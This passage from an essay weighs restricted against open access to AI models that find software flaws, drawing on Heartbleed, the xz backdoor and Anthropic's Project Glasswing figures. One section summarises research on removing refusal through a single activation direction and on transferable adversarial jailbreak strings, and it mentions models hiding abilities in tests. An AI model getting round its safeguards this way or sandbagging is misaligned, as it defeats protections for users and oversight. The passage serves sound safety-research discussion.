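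Differences in skill favour a small group if the holder can tell who the experts are. Ten experts, each with a 20% chance of finding the flaw, would together have an 89% chance of finding it and a 1% chance of a leak. Differences in carefulness also matter. If one member of a 50-member group has a 5% chance of leaking instead of 0.1%, the group's risk almost doubles, from 4.9% to 9.5%.

The model also counts only members, but strangers got into Mythos Preview on its first day through one of Anthropic's contractors. A holder that uses the model to choose a group size should count its suppliers too.

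### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was alive by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the actual message, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive other data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or its private key.

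OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012. Anyone could read it, but very few people did, even though millions depended on OpenSSL. The flaw became public only in April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon had found it separately. At that time the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

This is the case of the idle reviewers in the group-size model. If ten people had looked closely, each with a 2% chance of seeing the mistake, the chance that at least one of them found it would have been only 18%, however many others were free to look. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began paying for work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects, since some reviewers needed to be paid even though the code was open to them.

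An unknown person or group using the name Jia Tan deliberately put a backdoor in xz, a set of tools for compressing files. Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the project's tired volunteer maintainer and gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained hidden code that could let the attacker run commands on some Linux computers through their remote login service.

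Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release and before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

Freund was working on a database and wasn't looking for backdoors, so no scheme for vetting security researchers would have picked him. He could trace the problem to its source because the software was on his machine and he didn't need permission to examine it. This is strong evidence that outsiders catch things nobody planned to look for.

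The xz backdoor is weaker evidence that open reviewers catch backdoors reliably. Part of the code that activated it was in the packages users downloaded but not in the project's public repository, so even a diligent reader of the repository could have missed it. If the attackers had written more efficient code, Freund might have had no reason to investigate. We also don't know how many other backdoors remain undetected. And Jia Tan got in by earning trust over years of useful work, which could also defeat a vetting process.

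The holder of a hosted model can get some of the same benefit by letting ordinary users report anything odd. But unlike Freund, who could inspect xz itself, those users can't inspect the model to find the cause, so they have to rely on the holder to investigate.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Restricting a model helps defenders only if they find the flaws that attackers would have found. If the two sides never found the same flaws, defenders could fix thousands without removing any that attackers would use.

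Two studies from 2017 measured this overlap, before AI models were any good at finding software flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in browsers and Android phones, and found that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studied about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

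Differences between the populations probably explain much of the gap. Many people look for browser flaws because companies pay for them, while the exploits in the RAND study came from a group that had good reason to keep the ones nobody else was finding.

If defenders found 10,000 flaws and left them all unpatched for a year, someone else would find 570 of them at RAND's rate, or 1,500 to 2,000 at the higher rates. Discoveries of the same flaw also come in clusters, so an annual average can make a delay look safer than it is. Mehta and Codenomicon found Heartbleed within weeks of each other, after nobody had reported it for two years.

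AI has probably raised the overlap, because developers train similar models on much the same public code. This makes a head start more valuable and slow patching more dangerous, since defenders using one company's model will tend to find the same flaws as attackers using another's. Separate teams have already found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a flaw in OpenSSL that another firm, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers.

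Anthropic's count of duplicate findings doesn't measure how often outsiders find the same flaws. By November, the company had marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in its public list of findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, though VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the increase in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates do suggest that repeated scans by the same family of models keep flagging the same places, as reviewers with shared blind spots would.

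### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the largest test so far of giving a powerful cyber model to a small group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, Mythos Preview, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

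Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described on 22 May how the first 50 or so partners had found their 10,000 serious flaws. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

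Anthropic's own staff had meanwhile used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%).

Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 had been patched. It said the count was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers release patches without announcing them, and open-source maintainers were already overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, so Anthropic called patching the bottleneck. Finding bugs, which Torvalds had called the harder job, had become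 easier than fixing them.

The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added in June were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. In the simple model above, growing from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 18%. Anthropic accepted some extra risk of a leak in exchange for wider protection, although the new members had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

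### What happened to the findings

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its work on open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

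Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the firms' review, so the stages aren't a simple sequence. It reported only 1,862 after that review, so up to 4,100 findings that experts had confirmed may still have been unreported. The real number is lower because some turned out to be duplicates.

Critics see these results as a failure, but the fix rate reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is too harsh. It comes from a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's list, or about 0.6% of everything the models had found. Most of the 37,966 findings are unchecked, and maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. By Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they had received. The list also leaves out the partners' work on their own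 products. Mozilla fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the 217 Garrity counted.

But 12% after seven months is still poor, and it isn't clear why Anthropic reports 629 patches in total but lists 217. Garrity found a similar mismatch in September, when the total was 421 and the list had 202. Between then and 2 November, the models flagged about 11,800 more possible flaws and, by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers released 208 more patches, or one for every 57 new findings.

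The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Of the flaws that maintainers rated for severity themselves, they rated 51% high or critical, while Claude had rated 92% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, he and his team had assessed 25 and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Experts have searched curl for years, so it may have fewer flaws left to find than most projects. These reports also hadn't gone through human review, so the curl results don't directly contradict the other firms' 94.2% approval rate. But a maintainer who gets unreviewed reports may spend most of the time on false alarms.

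VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders may have patched the flaws in time, or attackers may have exploited some undetected, so the figure is weak evidence for that claim.

In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could start at once because they were fixing their own code, whereas a volunteer maintainer has to read a stranger's report, reproduce the bug and find time to fix it. Wider access to a model helps most when the people who get it can change the software.

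### Why critics want the group opened

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in each model's internal activity. When the researchers erased that direction, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Ordinary hosted access doesn't allow users to alter a model's internal activity in this way. The findings gave everyone a clear reason to distrust refusal training as a protection for published weights.

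Open models can also help outsiders test closed ones. A year earlier, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to build strings of odd-looking text that made the models obey harmful requests, and found that some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems. Attackers can use both discoveries too. But both teams worked with models much weaker than today's best, so a developer could support this kind of research by releasing a less dangerous model. A weaker model won't be enough for studying things only the strongest models do, such as hiding their abilities during a test.

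A second objection is that small groups concentrate power. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners in Glasswing, sell security products, and a competitor without access to the same model may lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Whoever holds the model also builds up a private list of other people's security weaknesses. Anthropic had tens of thousands of unchecked findings in November, and a thief who stole them would have a good start even without access to the model.

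In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI objected to limiting access to a small group, saying it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed to decide access by objective criteria and to automate more of the process over time. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the reasoning was that defenders should get the tools faster than attackers can adapt. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the plan also rejects unrestricted release. OpenAI had a commercial interest in criticising a rival's approach, and it later limited its own GPT-6 Cyber to a select group. The criticism is still fair, because a water company can be attacked whether or not anyone has chosen it as a partner.

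Closed groups are also hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the early figures and called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. But the same secrecy would also hide weak results, and outsiders in June had no way to tell whether the results were weak.

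### Goldwasser's case for continuing research

The most careful argument for openness comes from cryptography, where experts have long trusted a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, applied this argument to AI after the December 2026 disclosures about weaknesses in current systems. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be cautious about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves.

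She gives two main reasons. The first is that decades of open research, independent review and deliberate attack have made modern cryptography strong, so people should trust a system because it has survived attacks, not because nobody has tried to break it. The second is that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a legitimate laboratory stops looking for weaknesses, a hostile one can carry on, and defenders will learn of them later.

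Goldwasser's example is work on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are regular grids of points, and some of the leading quantum-resistant methods rely on them. AI had helped to find a new attack on certain structured lattices. She says that using it against today's systems would take a quantum computer of astronomical size, and that the work didn't improve ordinary attacks on mainstream lattice methods. Publication therefore gave attackers little they could use soon and gave cryptographers time to choose safer designs.

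Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument for continued research and eventual publication is still convincing, and she welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics in the meantime. But her argument doesn't support publishing the weights of a model that finds such attacks. A developer could follow all her advice and still give only vetted cryptographers access to the model, provided it admitted enough of them and let them publish.

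Her reasoning also applies poorly to biology. When researchers break an encryption method, engineers can replace it with a better one, even if that takes years. Nobody can replace the human immune system, so publishing a way to defeat it would help attackers much more than defenders.

### Why a holder might start small

A holder can always admit more people later, but it can't recall weights it has published. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that releasing a model would cause $10 billion of harm, and that otherwise the release would bring $500 million of benefits. Releasing now has an expected value of:

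0.9 × $500 million − 0.1 × $10 billion = −$550 million

Suppose six months of restricted use would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would lose half the benefits. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × $250 million, or $225 million. With these invented figures, waiting is better if the chance of serious harm is above about 2.4%. If the chance is lower, or if the developer wouldn't learn anything from the delay, the developer should release the model at once.

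Slow repair is another reason to prefer a small trusted group. Open release gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. An attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and persuade everyone to install it. When serious flaws take two weeks to patch and far longer to patch everywhere, equal access favours the attacker, at least until the backlog of unpatched flaws shrinks.

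Glasswing's results also weaken the main argument for adding people. Raymond assumed that a project lacked people to notice problems, but in November Anthropic lacked people to check and repair them. A thousand more groups scanning the same open-source projects would mostly have sent Stenberg more reports. They might help with software nobody has scanned, such as a regional hospital's custom programs, where the staff can also install the fix.

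Even so, this argument for restriction weakens over time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. As models available to everyone improve, a small group has less to protect, and outsiders lose more by being excluded.

For a model that can build attacks, it makes sense to start with a small group and widen access later. The case for wide access is much stronger when outsiders want to test the model itself for faults, because they can do that on a hosted model without getting a copy.

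### Ways to keep outsiders involved

A holder can recover some of the reviewers it loses, but each method leaves someone out.

| Method | What it preserves | Who is still left out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for good-faith testers | Unpaid testing by people the holder doesn't know | People in sanctioned countries, and anyone who needs the weights |
| Bounties | Reports of faults that someone can demonstrate | People with a well-founded suspicion but no working attack |
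| Researcher access | Long, serious studies of the restricted model | Researchers with no institution, and people like Freund who weren't planning to look |
| Published criteria | Public argument about who gets in | Everyone who doesn't meet them |
| Scanning on behalf of outsiders | Checks of software whose owners have no access | New projects, most copies of existing ones, and overloaded maintainers |
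| Delayed release | Full examination by anyone, eventually | Everyone during the delay |
| Planned widening | A place for more kinds of member over time | Those at the end of the queue |

Legal protection is the easiest of these to provide. A tester who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may break the company's terms and risks a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts for their research. The second promise matters at least as much, since a researcher without an account can't test the model. A company can't waive criminal law or make promises for other companies, so a statute would protect testers better.

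Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly, but it excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. That may be unavoidable for an American company, but a researcher in Tehran can find the same faults as a researcher elsewhere. Where the law allows, holders should at least be able to receive such reports through a partner in another country.

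Bounties attract people who would otherwise ignore the model or sell what they find. Anthropic requires participants in its bounty programme to validate each flaw and submit a working demonstration, so its staff don't have to check thousands of guesses. In cybersecurity, though, an outsider may be unable to build the demonstration because the public models refuse to help. A holder could also accept partial reports and make a small payment if its own staff confirm the problem. Bounties direct attention to whatever the holder pays for, and they give testers no channel for uncomfortable questions about the holder's choice of members.

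Researcher access goes deeper than either, particularly if researchers can publish without the holder's approval, but as usual with vetting, selection is biased towards established institutions. Formal auditors can see more than academics but are too few to replace them. The holder could find unexpected reviewers by reserving some places for a lottery among applicants who pass a basic identity check. Those chosen would have access only to the safeguards, not to the most dangerous abilities. Freund would probably never have applied, so the holder should also take reports from ordinary users seriously.

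Publishing the criteria costs almost nothing and lets a rejected applicant or a journalist notice a pattern, but it gives nobody any more access to the model. A holder can go further and publish evidence about its results that outsiders can verify later. For each flaw on its list, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the full details:

1. Anthropic writes up the flaw and runs the text through a standard formula that produces the hash.
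2. It publishes the hash but keeps the text secret, because nobody can practically work backwards from one to the other.
3. When the period of secrecy ends, it publishes the text.
4. Anyone can run the formula again. If the result doesn't match, someone has changed the text.

Publishing the hashes partly answers Schneier, since Anthropic can't quietly rewrite its claims afterward. But outsiders can't check the details until the secrecy ends, and the dates for the hashes come from Anthropic's own records. The list also covers only about a fifth of what the models have found. Anthropic updated it rarely at first, and outsiders would learn more from weekly updates.

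Scanning outsiders' code for them gives them the results without the tool. In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects for free and sends the findings directly to maintainers who sign up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), new projects usually don't qualify, and the service suits projects that can already keep up with serious reports. So the maintainer of a neglected library, such as OpenSSL in 2012, may get no help. For such projects, the holder should pay someone to write the patch and send it with the report.

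A delayed release would let everyone examine the weights after a fixed period, when most of the flaws the model can find have patches. This suits cyber models better than biological ones. However, outsiders would be studying an older model than the one members use, some of whose faults will be new. The holder should make the release date depend on what happens during the delay, such as how many serious findings still lack patches, and have someone outside the company check whether the conditions have been met.

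Anthropic has so far widened access in planned steps. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said it was working towards general access but still lacked strong enough safeguards. By December its Mythos 5.2 model was available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists through its trusted access programmes. Outsiders, however, have had no timetable. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the Trump administration had considered an order that would let the government share AI-discovered flaws with critical institutions before a model's release, but postponed the signing after objections from the industry and Trump himself. Without such a rule, an organisation outside the group has to wait for the model's holder to invite it.

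A holder could publish the order in which it will widen access and the test for each step. The first 50 places might go to companies that maintain their own widely used software, as they did in Glasswing. The next 150 could go mainly to people who can repair flaws, such as maintainers and the firms that check reports for them, because that is where the backlog is. After the first 200, the model's results suggest choosing members who differ from those already admitted, such as people with other tools, other languages and software that nobody has scanned. If many findings are still unpatched when a step comes due, the holder should spend the money on repairs before it admits more people to look for flaws.
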